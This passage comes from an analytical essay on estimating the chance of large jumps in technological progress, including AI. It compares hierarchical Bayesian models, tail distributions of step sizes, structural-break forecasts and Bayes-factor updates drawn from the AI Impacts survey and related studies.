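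The best-known illustration of the problem is Donald Rubin's 1981 analysis of coaching for the Scholastic Aptitude Test, an American college entrance exam scored from 200 to 800. Eight schools ran separate experiments, and Rubin wanted to know how much the effect of coaching differed between them. In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) reanalysed the data with several priors for the standard deviation of the coaching effect between schools.

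With a uniform prior, which treats all standard deviations as equally plausible, the results mostly supported values below 20 points, with a tail of larger ones. Gelman then tried the inverse-gamma family, which many statisticians had used because they considered it uninformative. One version concentrated on values between 0.5 and 5 points. The data fit all values in that range almost equally well, so the posterior closely matched the prior. Another version had an even sharper peak near zero and distorted the results further.

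The uniform prior worked well for eight schools but failed when Gelman kept only the first three. The posterior then had a very long tail that included unreasonably large differences between schools. Overestimating these differences leads to too little pooling. With one or two groups, the uniform prior leads to an infinite standard deviation and no pooling, whatever the data.

Gelman recommended the uniform prior as a default unless there are fewer than about five groups. For fewer groups, he suggested a half-Cauchy distribution, which is highest at zero and declines slowly, with a scale somewhat above the differences one expects. For the three schools, a scale of 25 points removed most of the unrealistic tail. Advice has since shifted again, to the half-normal distribution, which has a much thinner tail and is the preferred choice in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance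 parameters* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog.

Four kinds of metric are too few to meet Gelman's threshold, and there is no standard prior to use instead. *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020), which is about combining medical studies, notes that researchers have reached no consensus on how to specify such priors in general. Medicine has many earlier analyses that show how much studies usually differ, but no comparable collection exists for jumps in technology. *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis* (2022) uses the medical analyses to construct a prior, and in an example with two studies the posterior remains very similar to it.

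A forecaster should therefore report the results under several priors for k. The table below uses four, each with a uniform prior on m. The first is the prior that the Stan documentation uses for baseball, proportional to k^−2.5 for k above 1, which favours large differences between groups. The second is close to Gelman's uniform prior, because it makes every possible spread between groups equally plausible for a given m. The other two are uniform on a logarithmic scale. The last covers only values from 10 to 100, which suits a forecaster who is confident before seeing the data that kinds of metric differ little.

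| Prior for k | Median k after the data | Product performance | Product feature | A new kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to k^−2.5, above 1 | 1.7 | 9% | 65% | 35% |
| Uniform on the spread between groups | 2.8 | 12% | 62% | 35% |
| Log-uniform, 1 to 100 | 3.7 | 15% | 60% | 35% |
| Log-uniform, 10 to 100 | 18 | 28% | 51% | 36% |

The choice of prior changes the estimate for performance measures by a factor of three, so a single figure of 13% would be misleading. The estimate is about 9% to 15%, or 28% for someone who doubts that the kind of metric matters.

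The estimate for a new kind of metric is stable at about 35%. This is below the overall share of 39%, which the 16 product features dominate. If kinds differ a lot, the full model treats each kind as roughly one observation of m, which moves the estimate toward 30%, the simple average of the four shares. The uniform prior on m raises the result slightly.

*From mechanism to phenotype*, a review of medical trials, explains that Bayesian methods do not cure the problem of small samples. When data are sparse, these methods give more weight to the prior, which can stabilise an estimate without making it more precise. A hierarchical model of 38 trends does much the same. It gives a sensible compromise for the six performance measures, but the width of the resulting estimate depends on an assumption about k.

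### Forecasting a new trend

What the model implies for a new trend depends on how the trend relates to the ones in the survey.

If a new trend belongs to a known kind, its forecast is the shrinkage estimate for that kind. With k = 3 and m = 0.39, a new performance measure has a 13% chance of a large jump over a history like those in the survey.

Forecasters may care about a whole field rather than one metric. An AI Impacts researcher, commenting on *a prior for technological discontinuities*, thought it plausible that AI is better treated as a broad category, because the jumps people worry about would substantially change the field. If five new performance measures each had an independent 13% chance of a large jump, the chance of at least one would be 51%. The hierarchical model, which can handle several metrics at once, gives 44% because the five share an uncertain rate. If that rate is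 low, there will probably be no large jump in any of them.

If the new trend belongs to a kind that is missing from the survey, there are no counts to add, and its rate is another draw from the common distribution. With k = 3, that distribution is Beta(1.18, 1.82), which has a mean of 0.39, a standard deviation of 0.24, and a 95% interval from 3% to 88%. The uniform distribution, which represents no knowledge, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.29. The model therefore provides very little information about how often an unfamiliar kind of metric jumps.

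The forecast for a single trend of a new kind should be the mean, 39%, whatever the spread. But the spread determines how quickly that forecast should change with new evidence. After one trend of the new kind fails to jump, the estimate for the next falls from 39% to 30%, and after two it falls to 24%. Under complete pooling with a uniform prior, one trend without a jump would lower the estimate only from 40% to 39%. A forecaster who expects to classify AI as a new kind should therefore be ready to abandon the historical average after seeing a few relevant trends.

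The remaining possibility is that the new trend does not come from the same population as the survey's trends. In that case, the model can't be used to estimate the new trend's probability of a jump, because the common distribution describes only members of that population.

Medical statisticians face a version of this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several diseases that share a genetic mutation. Researchers sometimes add a disease partway through, as in a trial of the cancer drug vemurafenib, where they formed two new groups after recruitment had begun. *How to add baskets to an ongoing basket trial with information borrowing* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations to compare ways of analysing added groups. Borrowing information from the existing groups made it much easier to detect that a drug worked in the new one. But if the true response rates differed,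 borrowing pulled the estimates toward the common average and could make the drug look effective in a group where it didn't work.

The main model gives each group probability π of sharing the common distribution and probability 1 − π of having a separate prior. Researchers usually know little about π, so the suggested default is 50%. The separate prior is centred on a plausible guess and is deliberately weak, carrying about as much information as data from one patient.

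For AI, the forecast would then depend openly on two judgements, which are how likely an AI metric is to behave like the survey's performance measures and how likely a large jump is if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that the metric behaves like those measures, in which case a large jump has a 13% chance. If the separate prior for the other case has a mean of 50%, the combined forecast is 32%. If its mean is 5%, because the forecaster thinks a jump equal to a century of progress is nearly impossible on a fast trend, the combined forecast is 9%.

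Early evidence would provide little information about whether the metric belongs with the others. Suppose that two trends of a new kind both lack a large jump. This result has a 43% chance if the new kind shares the common distribution with k = 3, and a 33% chance if its rate has a separate uniform prior. The probability that the new kind belongs with the others therefore rises only from 50% to 56%.

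### Adding years of exposure

So far, each trend has counted equally, however long anyone followed it. To use years instead, the forecaster can replace the Beta distribution with a Gamma distribution. Each kind of metric now has its own yearly rate, drawn from a common distribution with mean r and a weight of B years. The shrinkage formula keeps its form:

estimated yearly rate = (B × r + jumps) / (B + years observed)

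Suppose that the average rate is 0.13% a year, that B is 500 years, and that two kinds of metric have never jumped, one in 60 years of records and the other in 600. The estimate for the first is 0.12% a year, barely below the average, and the estimate for the second is 0.06%. Counting trends instead of years of records could have hidden this difference.

Epidemiologists use the same structure for rare diseases. Another set of lecture notes, also called *Hierarchical models*, applies it to county kidney cancer deaths, with population as the exposure. Counties with few observations get estimates close to the national rate.

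This version assumes that the chance of a jump is constant over time within each kind of technology. As before, the count of years should start only when records become good enough to assess.

### Adding features of the groups

A model can also include reasons why some kinds of metric jump more than others. The usual way is to work with log odds, which can take any value, and write

log odds of a jump = average + effect of each feature + remaining difference

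The remaining difference is what partial pooling shrinks.

The survey's classification suggests two predictors: whether a metric is technical or describes a product, and whether it measures a single feature or overall performance. With both, we can forecast the probability of a jump for technical performance measures, which have no row in the survey's breakdown. The estimates with k = 3 are 64% for product features and 38% for technical features, a difference of 1.07 in log odds. Subtracting this difference from the log odds for product performance, which has an estimate of 13%, gives 5% for technical performance.

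That 5% assumes that being technical has the same effect on performance measures as on single features. The survey's grouped counts cannot test this because they have no separate count for the missing combination. Gelman also warns that estimating the effects of features may require more groups than estimating only the variation between groups. With four groups, estimating an average and two feature effects leaves only one degree of freedom for the remaining differences.

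A forecaster could have the model sort the groups into clusters instead of naming the features. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* describes models that share information only between groups in the same cluster. Product features might form one cluster and performance measures another. But four groups provide little basis for deciding which ones belong together.

No one appears to have published a hierarchical analysis of AI Impacts' jumps. The closest work is *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012), whose Step And Wait model draws the typical step sizes and waiting times of 25 technologies from shared distributions. Farmer and Lafond also pool information across technologies, by assuming that the technologies follow a similar process but improve at different rates and with different volatility. Neither work estimates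 how often a technology makes a jump worth a century of progress.

A much larger study shows that adding features can make forecasts worse. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) followed 204 capabilities of electronic components, such as current ratings and switching speeds, using records of about 1.7 million products. They tried to predict the years in which a capability would advance, meaning that the near-best value on the market improved by at least about 26%. An advance occurred in 270 of the 2,449 combinations of capability and year.

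M'Hamdi and Jeong's simpler model used four facts about a capability's own history. Their larger model added 20 features of the product market, including competition between manufacturers and the number of products. They tested each model only on years after those used to fit it. In 15 of 19 test years, the larger model was worse than the simpler one at ranking years with an advance above years without one. It was also overconfident. When its predicted probability of an advance was between 20% and 30%, averaging 24%, an advance followed only 11% of the time. This happened even though the fitting method penalised large effects, which limits the influence of weak features. They also found no product group whose advances were reliably easier to predict.

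An advance of 26% is far smaller than the jumps in the survey, and features of electronics markets may have little to do with the causes of either. Still, the study had 18 times as many advances as the survey has trends with large jumps. Fifteen such trends might be enough data for a model with one or two features chosen for strong reasons, but not for one with a long list of plausible causes.

### Adding a discount for selected cases

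The forecaster can also include the biased choice of trends as a parameter. Let c be the number of times higher the odds of a jump are in the survey than among ordinary trends:

odds for an ordinary trend = odds in the survey / c

We cannot estimate c from the survey alone, because the survey would look the same if c were twice as large and the odds for ordinary trends were half as large. The best available comparison for learning about c is Sempere's less selected list.

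Dividing the odds of a jump in AI Impacts' data (12 of 38 trends) by the odds in Sempere's (four of 50 technologies) gives a c of 5.3, almost the same as the earlier 5.4 from rounded shares. The usual approximation for the uncertainty of an odds ratio gives a 95% interval from 1.6 to 18.

Dividing the odds by 5.3 lowers the estimated chance of a large jump in an ordinary performance measure from 13% to 3%. Using the ends of the interval for c gives 1% and 9%. For product features, the estimate falls from 64% to 25%. The discount therefore changes the estimate for performance measures more than most of the priors for k do.

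This calculation assumes that selection explains the whole gap between the two data sets. But Sempere counted technologies and AI Impacts counted trends, so c also reflects that difference. It also reflects any error in the one-third figure that Sempere assumed, which the interval does not account for. Finally, the calculation applies a ratio for large, robust jumps to all large jumps.

The discount may also differ between kinds of metric. People easily notice an enormous ship or tower, so selection may have inflated the count for product features more than the count for performance measures. A separate c for each kind would allow for this, but Sempere's list does not classify technologies by kind of metric, so we would have to guess the values. The full discount is also too large for AI if people's suspicion that AI will jump is some evidence that it will.

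Including c is still better than leaving it out. Omitting it is the same as setting c to 1, which means assuming that the survey is representative, and AI Impacts explicitly denies that. Including c also lets readers see how much the forecast depends on the correction and substitute another value.

### Differences that the data do not record

Some differences between AI and past technologies don't appear in any of the survey's cases. For example, Sempere noted in *a prior for technological discontinuities* that the historical probabilities might apply only while humans do the research. Humans did the research behind all 38 trends, so the survey can't be used to compare human and automated research.

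A forecaster could add automated research to the model as a feature, but the estimate of its effect would come entirely from the prior. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on no effect, with a standard deviation of 1 in log odds. For a performance measure with a 13% chance of a large jump, the uncertainty in that prior alone gives a 95% range of 2% to 52%. Ten times as many historical trends would give more precise estimates of the 13% and of k, but the effect of automated research would be just as uncertain, because the added trends would also come from human research.

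## Using every step in a trend instead of only the rare jumps

A hierarchical model makes better use of the survey's jumps but still relies on very few of them. On average, only 1.4% of the new data points in a trend that AI Impacts examined were large, robust jumps, so counting jumps ignores the sizes of nearly all the steps. An alternative is to fit a probability distribution to all the steps and use its tail, which covers extreme values, to estimate the chance of a huge one. Engineers similarly use a century of river levels to estimate the height of a once-in-500-years flood. Grace listed the distribution of step sizes among the survey's open questions because a recognisable distribution would help show how likely rare large steps are.

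### Steps and waits in 25 technologies

In the Step And Wait model of Sood and colleagues, a technology's performance stays flat for a while, rises all at once, then stays flat again. They fitted the model to 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, desktop printers, display monitors, desktop memory, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as lumens per watt for a lamp, and they counted every improvement as a step, however small.

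The sizes of the steps and the lengths of the waits both follow Gamma distributions, which allow only positive values and have a long upper tail. Each technology has its own typical step and its own typical wait, and the model draws these from distributions shared by all the technologies. This is partial pooling again, applied to sizes and waits instead of to the chance of a jump. Leaving other influences aside, the forecast for the next step is a weighted average:

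predicted step = (M × n × own average + (α − 1) × shared average) / (M × n + α − 1)

Here n is the number of steps the technology has taken, M is the shape of the Gamma distribution for steps, and α is larger when the typical step varies less between technologies. A technology with no history has n = 0, so its forecast is the shared average. The forecast for the next wait works the same way.

The model then adjusts both forecasts for covariates, which are recorded features of the technology and its market. Newer technologies had larger steps and shorter waits between them. Steps were smaller and waits longer when more technologies competed in the same market. A forecaster can therefore predict the path of a completely new technology from its date of introduction and the number of competitors.

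Technologies from the same market generally had similar steps and waits. This supports borrowing data mostly from closely related technologies, as a forecaster would under partial exchangeability. Other displays are an obvious group to borrow from when forecasting a new kind of display, but none of the six markets is as close a match for AI.

### What the five-year test rewarded

Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of data for each technology and compared the model's forecasts with those of competing models. To make the comparison fairer, they used versions of the main competing models that pooled information across technologies too. The logistic, Bass and Gompertz models are S-shaped curves, the exponential model has the form of Moore's law, and the Gupta and Tobit II models also allow irregular steps. The table gives the median absolute error, with performance on a logarithmic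 scale.

| Model | Without covariates | With covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change from the last value | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.55 |

Step And Wait had the lowest median error both with and without covariates. Without covariates, a forecast of no change came second, which suggests that much of Step And Wait's accuracy came from predicting pauses. The results for individual technologies also suggest this. With covariates, Step And Wait was best or tied for best on ten of the 25 technologies, and on five of those its error was 0.00, which a nearly flat forecast would achieve if the technology didn't change. Every model had an error above 0.8 for light-emitting diodes, laser printers and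 magneto-optical memory.

The benefit of covariates is also less clear than the table suggests. When Sood and colleagues added covariates to Step And Wait, its median error rose from 5% to 7% of the technology's performance level, while the no-change forecast had an error of 6%. As in the electronics study by M'Hamdi and Jeong, extra features do not reliably improve a forecast.

A good score over five years is therefore weak evidence about very large steps. But the model does imply a probability for them, and it shows why a jump of the same number of years can be ordinary in one technology and nearly impossible in another. Suppose steps follow the exponential distribution, the simplest Gamma distribution, so the chance of a step more than x times the average is e^(−x). After an average wait, a ten-year jump must equal the progress expected over that wait plus ten more years, so it is 1 +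 10/wait times the average step, with the wait in years.

Sood and colleagues estimate that the average wait between steps is 19.7 years for incandescent lamps and 1.9 years for optical fibre. For the lamps, a ten-year jump is a step 1.5 times the average, which has a 22% chance at each step. For fibre, it is 6.3 times the average and has a 0.2% chance. Fibre takes about ten times as many steps per year, but its yearly chance of a ten-year jump is about a tenth of the lamps'. A 100-year jump has a 0.2% chance at each step for the lamps and practically none for fibre. If a metric reaches a new record every six months, as many AI metrics do, a ten-year jump would require a step 21 times its average.

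These figures treat the average step as known, but the likelihood in the Sood and colleagues online appendix averages over each technology's unknown typical step, which produces a much heavier tail. For example, with M = 1 and α = 3, a new technology has a 0.5% chance that its first step will be at least ten times the expected size. After ten steps that average the expected size, the chance for the next step falls to 0.04%. If the forecaster knew the true average, it would be 0.005%. Most of the initial 0.5% comes from uncertainty about the technology's average step, which shrinks as the record grows.

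### Pooled forecast errors for 53 technologies

The same kind of ignorance matters in Farmer and Lafond's work on technology costs. They model the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift, in which the yearly change is the technology's average rate plus a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so an unusually good year permanently lowers the starting point for later forecasts. Each technology has its own rate of improvement and its own K, the standard deviation of its yearly shocks.

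To forecast τ years ahead, they extend the average change over the last m years. The forecast can miss because this average differs from the true rate, and because new shocks arrive after the forecast. If the shocks are independent, the two together give an error with variance

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the estimated noise and by the square root of τ + τ²/m. This puts a one-year forecast for beer and a 20-year forecast for transistors on the same scale. All the rescaled errors should then follow a single Student t distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has heavier tails because the noise, K, is estimated from only m changes and the estimate is sometimes far too low.

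Farmer and Lafond tested their model by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. From every possible date, they used the latest five changes in cost to forecast each later year, up to 20 years ahead, which produced 6,391 forecasts. The squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would imply, but the model fitted well once they allowed shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. The rescaled errors of all the technologies then closely matched the predicted Student distribution. At long horizons, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

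Some of the 53 trends changed abruptly during the period. The model does not represent these breaks, but the observed errors already include their effects. Farmer and Lafond conclude that the breaks were not large or common enough to make costs unpredictable. A forecaster who uses the pooled errors and then adds a separate allowance for breaks of the same kind would count them twice.

Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, report that this kind of extrapolation has now outperformed several alternatives on about 60 technologies. One version, Moore's law, extrapolates cost against time, and the other, Wright's law, against cumulative production. The two have given similar forecasts because production usually grew exponentially, and it is still unclear which is better. The choice would matter if production suddenly multiplied, because a drop in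 cost could then be a large jump under Moore's law but exactly on trend under Wright's law.

Baumgärtner and Farmer's forecasts also show how a smooth record can mislead. The cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year, but other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation and permits, have not. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. Nobody could predict this from past steps in the total cost alone.

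### How the tail decides the answer

A typical technology might have a cost that falls by 10% a year with noise of 10%, both measured in logarithms. The line that Farmer and Lafond fitted to their technologies gives noise of 9.6% at that rate. For a ten-year jump within a single year, the cost has to fall by 11 years of progress, ten more than expected. That is a shock of ten standard deviations, and its probability depends almost entirely on the distribution of the noise.

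| Assumption about the yearly shocks | Chance of a ten-year jump in a given year |
|---|---|
| Normal, noise known exactly | 1 in 10^23 |
| Normal, noise estimated from 16 changes | 1 in 27 million |
| Normal, noise estimated from 5 changes | 1 in 2,500 |
| Student t with 7 degrees of freedom, noise known | 1 in 290,000 |
| Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, noise known | 1 in 4,800 |
| Normal, but one year in 1,000 is ten times as noisy | 1 in 6,300 |

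The third row, 0.04%, comes from Farmer and Lafond's formula with a five-year window. The shocks in that row are normal, and the whole difference from the first row comes from uncertainty about the noise and the rate of improvement. With 16 years of data for the same technology, the formula gives a chance about ten thousand times smaller, so the 0.04% is not an estimate of how often technologies jump. To estimate the chance of a real jump, a forecaster has to know the shape of the shocks themselves, as in the last three rows.

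The cost data provide little help here. Farmer and Lafond found little evidence of heavy tails, but their check concerned the average size of errors. When they simulated shocks from Student distributions with 3 and 7 degrees of freedom, the errors grew mainly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were also too large for the simple model at long horizons. Heavy tails were therefore not the main reason for the mismatch. The shocks to real technologies could still have had somewhat heavy tails, and the table shows that even a modest departure from normality raises the chance of a ten-year jump by many orders of magnitude.

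The sample is also much smaller than it looks, because the 6,391 forecasts overlap heavily and come from only about 950 year-to-year changes in 53 series. If one year in 1,000 is ten times as noisy as usual, as in the last row, we would expect about one such year in the whole data set, so no statistical test could reliably distinguish this case from purely normal shocks.

For slow and noisy technologies, normally distributed noise is enough to explain a jump equal to ten years of progress. The cost of primary aluminium fell by about 2% a year with noise of 8%, so ten years of progress is only 2.5 standard deviations. A normal distribution gives a jump of that size a 0.6% chance in any year, and the cost may well rise again the next year. By contrast, transistor costs fell by 50% a year with noise of 24%, so a ten-year jump would be 21 standard deviations.

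### Costs chosen for availability and records chosen for jumps

The choice of cases makes jumps look rarer in the cost data than in the survey. Farmer and Lafond mainly used whatever series they could find, and 39 of their 53 are chemicals. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but it means the hindcasts may exclude technologies whose progress came in a single jump. Suppose a technology's cost stays constant for 15 years except for one large fall. The fall raises the average improvement and the estimated noise in the same proportion, so the test statistic is exactly 1 however large the fall is. The p-value is then about 17%, and the technology fails the 10% threshold.

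AI Impacts searched for jumps, which biases its sample in the opposite direction. It also mostly studied record performance. One extraordinary ship or gun can set a record, whereas a cost series usually describes what an industry charges or spends over a year. Nuclear weapons, for example, brought an enormous jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found only weak evidence about their cost-effectiveness, with no clear sign of any improvement over earlier explosives.

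The two samples imply very different estimates of how rare the largest jumps are. Of the 88 jumps of at least ten years in the survey, 39 were at least 100 years, so jumps of that size were about half as common. At the same ratio, about 17 would be at least 1,000 years, and the sizes AI Impacts has published include at least 15 that large. But under the Student distribution for a five-year window, a 100-year jump in the cost of the example technology is about 9,000 times rarer than a ten-year one.

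The survey's tail is so heavy partly because it mixes fast trends with very slow ones, where even a modest advance equals centuries of progress at the usual rate. A tail fitted to jumps measured in years therefore largely reflects how slow the slowest trends were, and it would greatly exaggerate the chance of a jump of a century's progress in a fast AI metric.

A better sample would have many series of record performance, chosen without regard to whether they contain jumps, with each step expressed as a multiple of the previous record. The Step And Wait data come closest because they track the best product on the market, but they cover only 25 technologies over 804 technology-years, which is too few to estimate the rate of an event that happens once in a thousand technology-years.

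### Forecasts that allow for new breaks

A forecaster can model jumps separately from ordinary years instead of fitting one distribution to both. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) divides a series at its breaks into regimes with constant parameters. At each break, the model draws new parameters from a distribution that all the regimes share, which it estimates from the regimes seen so far.

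The forecast also allows for future breaks. For next month, it relies mostly on the current regime. Over several years, the current regime is less likely to last, so the forecast gives more weight to new parameters drawn from the shared distribution. This produces a wider range of outcomes than a simple extrapolation would.

Pesaran and colleagues applied the method to monthly interest rates on US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast the rates for 1998 to 2002. The typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.00 to 2.06 for three standard methods that ignored breaks. Rates fell steeply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the most extreme tenth of the forecast range about two-thirds of the time when forecasts assumed no new break, and never when they allowed for breaks. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one series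 over five years, and that period probably included a break, which favours such a method.

A method's use of past data also affects how well it forecasts after a break. *SynForecast* (2026) describes a controlled test with 300 artificial monthly series, each in two versions identical except for one sudden shift in level. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was strongly affected by shifts within that window and almost unaffected by earlier ones. A statistical method that fitted the whole history lost a little accuracy from any shift at least six months old. The test measured only forecasts made after a shift, so it doesn't show how to predict one.

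Applying a break model to technology would require estimating how often breaks occur and how large they are. The Treasury bill series contained six breaks in about 600 months, enough to learn something about both. Technology series often have only 15 or 20 points and may contain no break at all, so most of the information would have to come from other technologies. The distribution of sizes is then the harder of the two to estimate. Suppose a trend has a 1% chance each year of a jump worth at least ten years. The chance of one worth at least a century is 0.4% a year if the survey's proportions hold, but about one in a million a year if the tail is as thin as in the example based on costs.

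## Updating the historical rate on evidence about AI

A count of past trends gives a starting probability for a technology about which a forecaster knows little else. Forecasters know much more than that about AI, and they can add what they know by multiplying odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a jump is coming than if it is not. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the factor is 1 and the forecast doesn't change.

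Sempere estimated that about 10% of technologies have a large, robust jump, then raised the figure to about 30% for AI in a single step, using forecasting experience and no formal method. This moves the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, which implies a Bayes factor of about 3.9. For technologies that jump at some point, Sempere also raised the yearly chance of a jump from 1% to 2%. Together, the two changes raise the chance of a jump in the next ten years from about 1% to 5.5%, which multiplies the odds by about 6.

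The effect of a given factor depends on the prior. The table applies four factors to estimates from the historical counts.

| Prior | Source of the prior | Factor 0.5 | Factor 2 | Factor 3.9 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Performance measures, discounted for selection | 2% | 6% | 11% | 24% |
| 8% | Sempere's list of technologies | 4% | 15% | 25% | 47% |
| 13% | Performance measures in the survey | 7% | 23% | 37% | 60% |
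| 32% | All trends in the survey | 19% | 48% | 65% | 82% |

A factor of 3.9 is hard to reach. Even if every trend that jumps shows a particular sign beforehand, seeing that sign provides this factor only if it is missing from at least 74% of the trends that never jump.

The only specific evidence Sempere mentioned was that GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, might have been a jump. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), ten times as many as the previous record-holder, which was only four months older. But that model was itself about eleven times the size of GPT-2, from 2019. At that pace a tenfold increase takes about a year, so GPT-3 was well under a year ahead of the trend. One reader objected that GPT-3 had only continued a known relationship between a model's resources and its performance. The reader also calculated that even a secret project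 with ten thousand times the usual budget would have been slightly under four years ahead of the trend in computing power. GPT-3 therefore accounts for very little of the 3.9.

### Arguments that the historical rate already covers

AI Impacts reviewed the common arguments for expecting a jump in AI and rejected several because they apply equally well to most other technologies. If nearly every technology has a feature, the historical rate already includes whatever jumps that feature caused. Raising the rate for AI because of it would count the feature twice. The feature is about as common among trends that jump as among those that don't, so its Bayes factor is about 1 and it barely changes the odds of a jump.

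The argument from deployment scaling fails this test because almost every product, especially software, is expensive to develop and much cheaper to reproduce. The argument is that a developer who has built one human-level AI system can run many copies of it, so the total amount of intelligence in the world might jump. AI Impacts gives the example of a new audio player, which can spread to many machines but on each one replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Cheap copying can amplify a jump in the quality of a single system, but it is hard to see how it could start one.

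The idea that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm is harder to dismiss. If researchers could find it in one step, they might make enormous progress. Supporters note that evolution produced human intelligence relatively quickly, and that the mental moves needed to play Go might be enough for many other intellectual tasks. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and jumps are still rare.

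That reply limits the argument but doesn't reduce its factor to 1, because only some technologies are simple. The chance of a jump among simple technologies can't exceed the overall rate divided by the share of technologies that are simple. If a fifth of technologies are simple and 8% of all technologies jump, the limit is 40%. If only 1% jump, the limit is 5%. The reply was stronger when AI Impacts wrote its review than it is now, because AI Impacts then considered the base rate extremely low.

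A less extreme case is more realistic. Suppose that a fifth of technologies are simple and that these jump three times as often as the others. An overall rate of 8% then implies that simple technologies jump about 17% of the time and the others about 6%. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance that intelligence is simple in this sense should move from 8% to about 11%. The move should be smaller if deep learning, the method behind current AI, is already the algorithm in question, because the step is then in the past and what remains is mostly adding hardware.

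An argument can pass the test and still be weak. One example is the argument that AI might jump because humans achieve far more than other apes after a short period of evolution. The historical rate can't include this case, since evolution is not one of the survey's technologies. But evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not scientific ability. AI Impacts doubts that humans were so far ahead of earlier hominids at surviving and reproducing, and suspects that language and the sharing of innovations explain much of the human advantage.

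### Whether the rate covers automated research

AI Impacts applied the same test to the intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. It argued that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run fast enough and far enough to dominate the world. It said it would take the argument more seriously if there were a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop, or if quantitative models implied very fast growth.

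Self-improvement has no counterpart in the sample, so the historical rate can't already include its effect. Updating on it therefore isn't double counting, but the Bayes factor has to be estimated from evidence outside the survey.

Since AI Impacts' review, Forethought has produced the kind of quantitative model it asked for, and researchers have begun to measure the loop directly. The evaluation organisation METR studied the AI developer Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 if it includes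 other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations.

The cause is also in dispute. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it, and that Anthropic's sped up by about the same amount in late 2025. Both speedups may simply have come from training models to reason at length, which Anthropic did later. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Anthropic's Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fit the data well. On either account, self-improvement explains less of the change than METR's estimate implies.

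Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research. If jumps come from research, a yearly jump rate of 0.1% becomes 0.2%. The chance that a given level of progress arrives in a jump stays at 14%, because jumps and ordinary progress both happen twice as fast. Faster research therefore makes a jump by a certain date more likely, but hardly changes the chance that AI will reach human level in a jump.

The speed-up might also compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. Even a change that drastic would not count as a jump under the survey's method if it came in frequent small steps.

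### The sign that preceded aeroplanes and missiles

A forecaster can also identify what caused past jumps and look for the same cause in AI. The first non-stop Atlantic flight and the first intercontinental missile produced jumps because a faster-improving technology could not set the record until it had the range to cross an ocean. The technology's high speed and growing range were both visible beforehand.

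The matching sign in AI would be a task on which AI systems are far ahead of people by some measure, but which they can't yet complete to the required standard. AI Impacts considers a version of this for self-driving cars, which may be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive in all circumstances. Usually people can use a machine's strengths before it replaces them, as drivers do with computer navigation, and the record then improves gradually. But a human driver who is still steering can't use a computer's speed, so that kind of advantage doesn't appear in the record until the machine takes over completely.

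Long research and software projects could fit this pattern. AI systems write and calculate much faster than people do, but one mistake partway through can ruin a long project. METR tracks this obstacle by estimating a system's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's updated estimates, the horizon used to double every seven months but doubles about every three and a half months among more recent models. Going from tasks of one working day to one working month takes about 4.3 doublings, or 15 months at the faster pace and 30 at the slower one.

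The resulting jump could be very large in the survey's units, even though a jump of a century's progress is nearly impossible on a fast AI metric. Suppose the record time for some kind of project has been falling by 1% a year, and AI systems become reliable enough to do it in a hundredth of the time. The record jumps by about 460 years of progress. The number is so big because the human trend is slow, and the AI systems' own abilities may have improved quite smoothly.

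AI Impacts gives a reason to expect value to jump less than technical performance. If guns were a hundred times more useful once they fired at just over 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, and buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price. Similarly, a company that badly wants a reliable result from AI can pay for repeated attempts and human checking before reliability becomes cheap.

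There are probably many thresholds at which AI begins to compete with people, and AI systems will probably cross them at different times. People vary in skill, and their advantage over machines varies from task to task.

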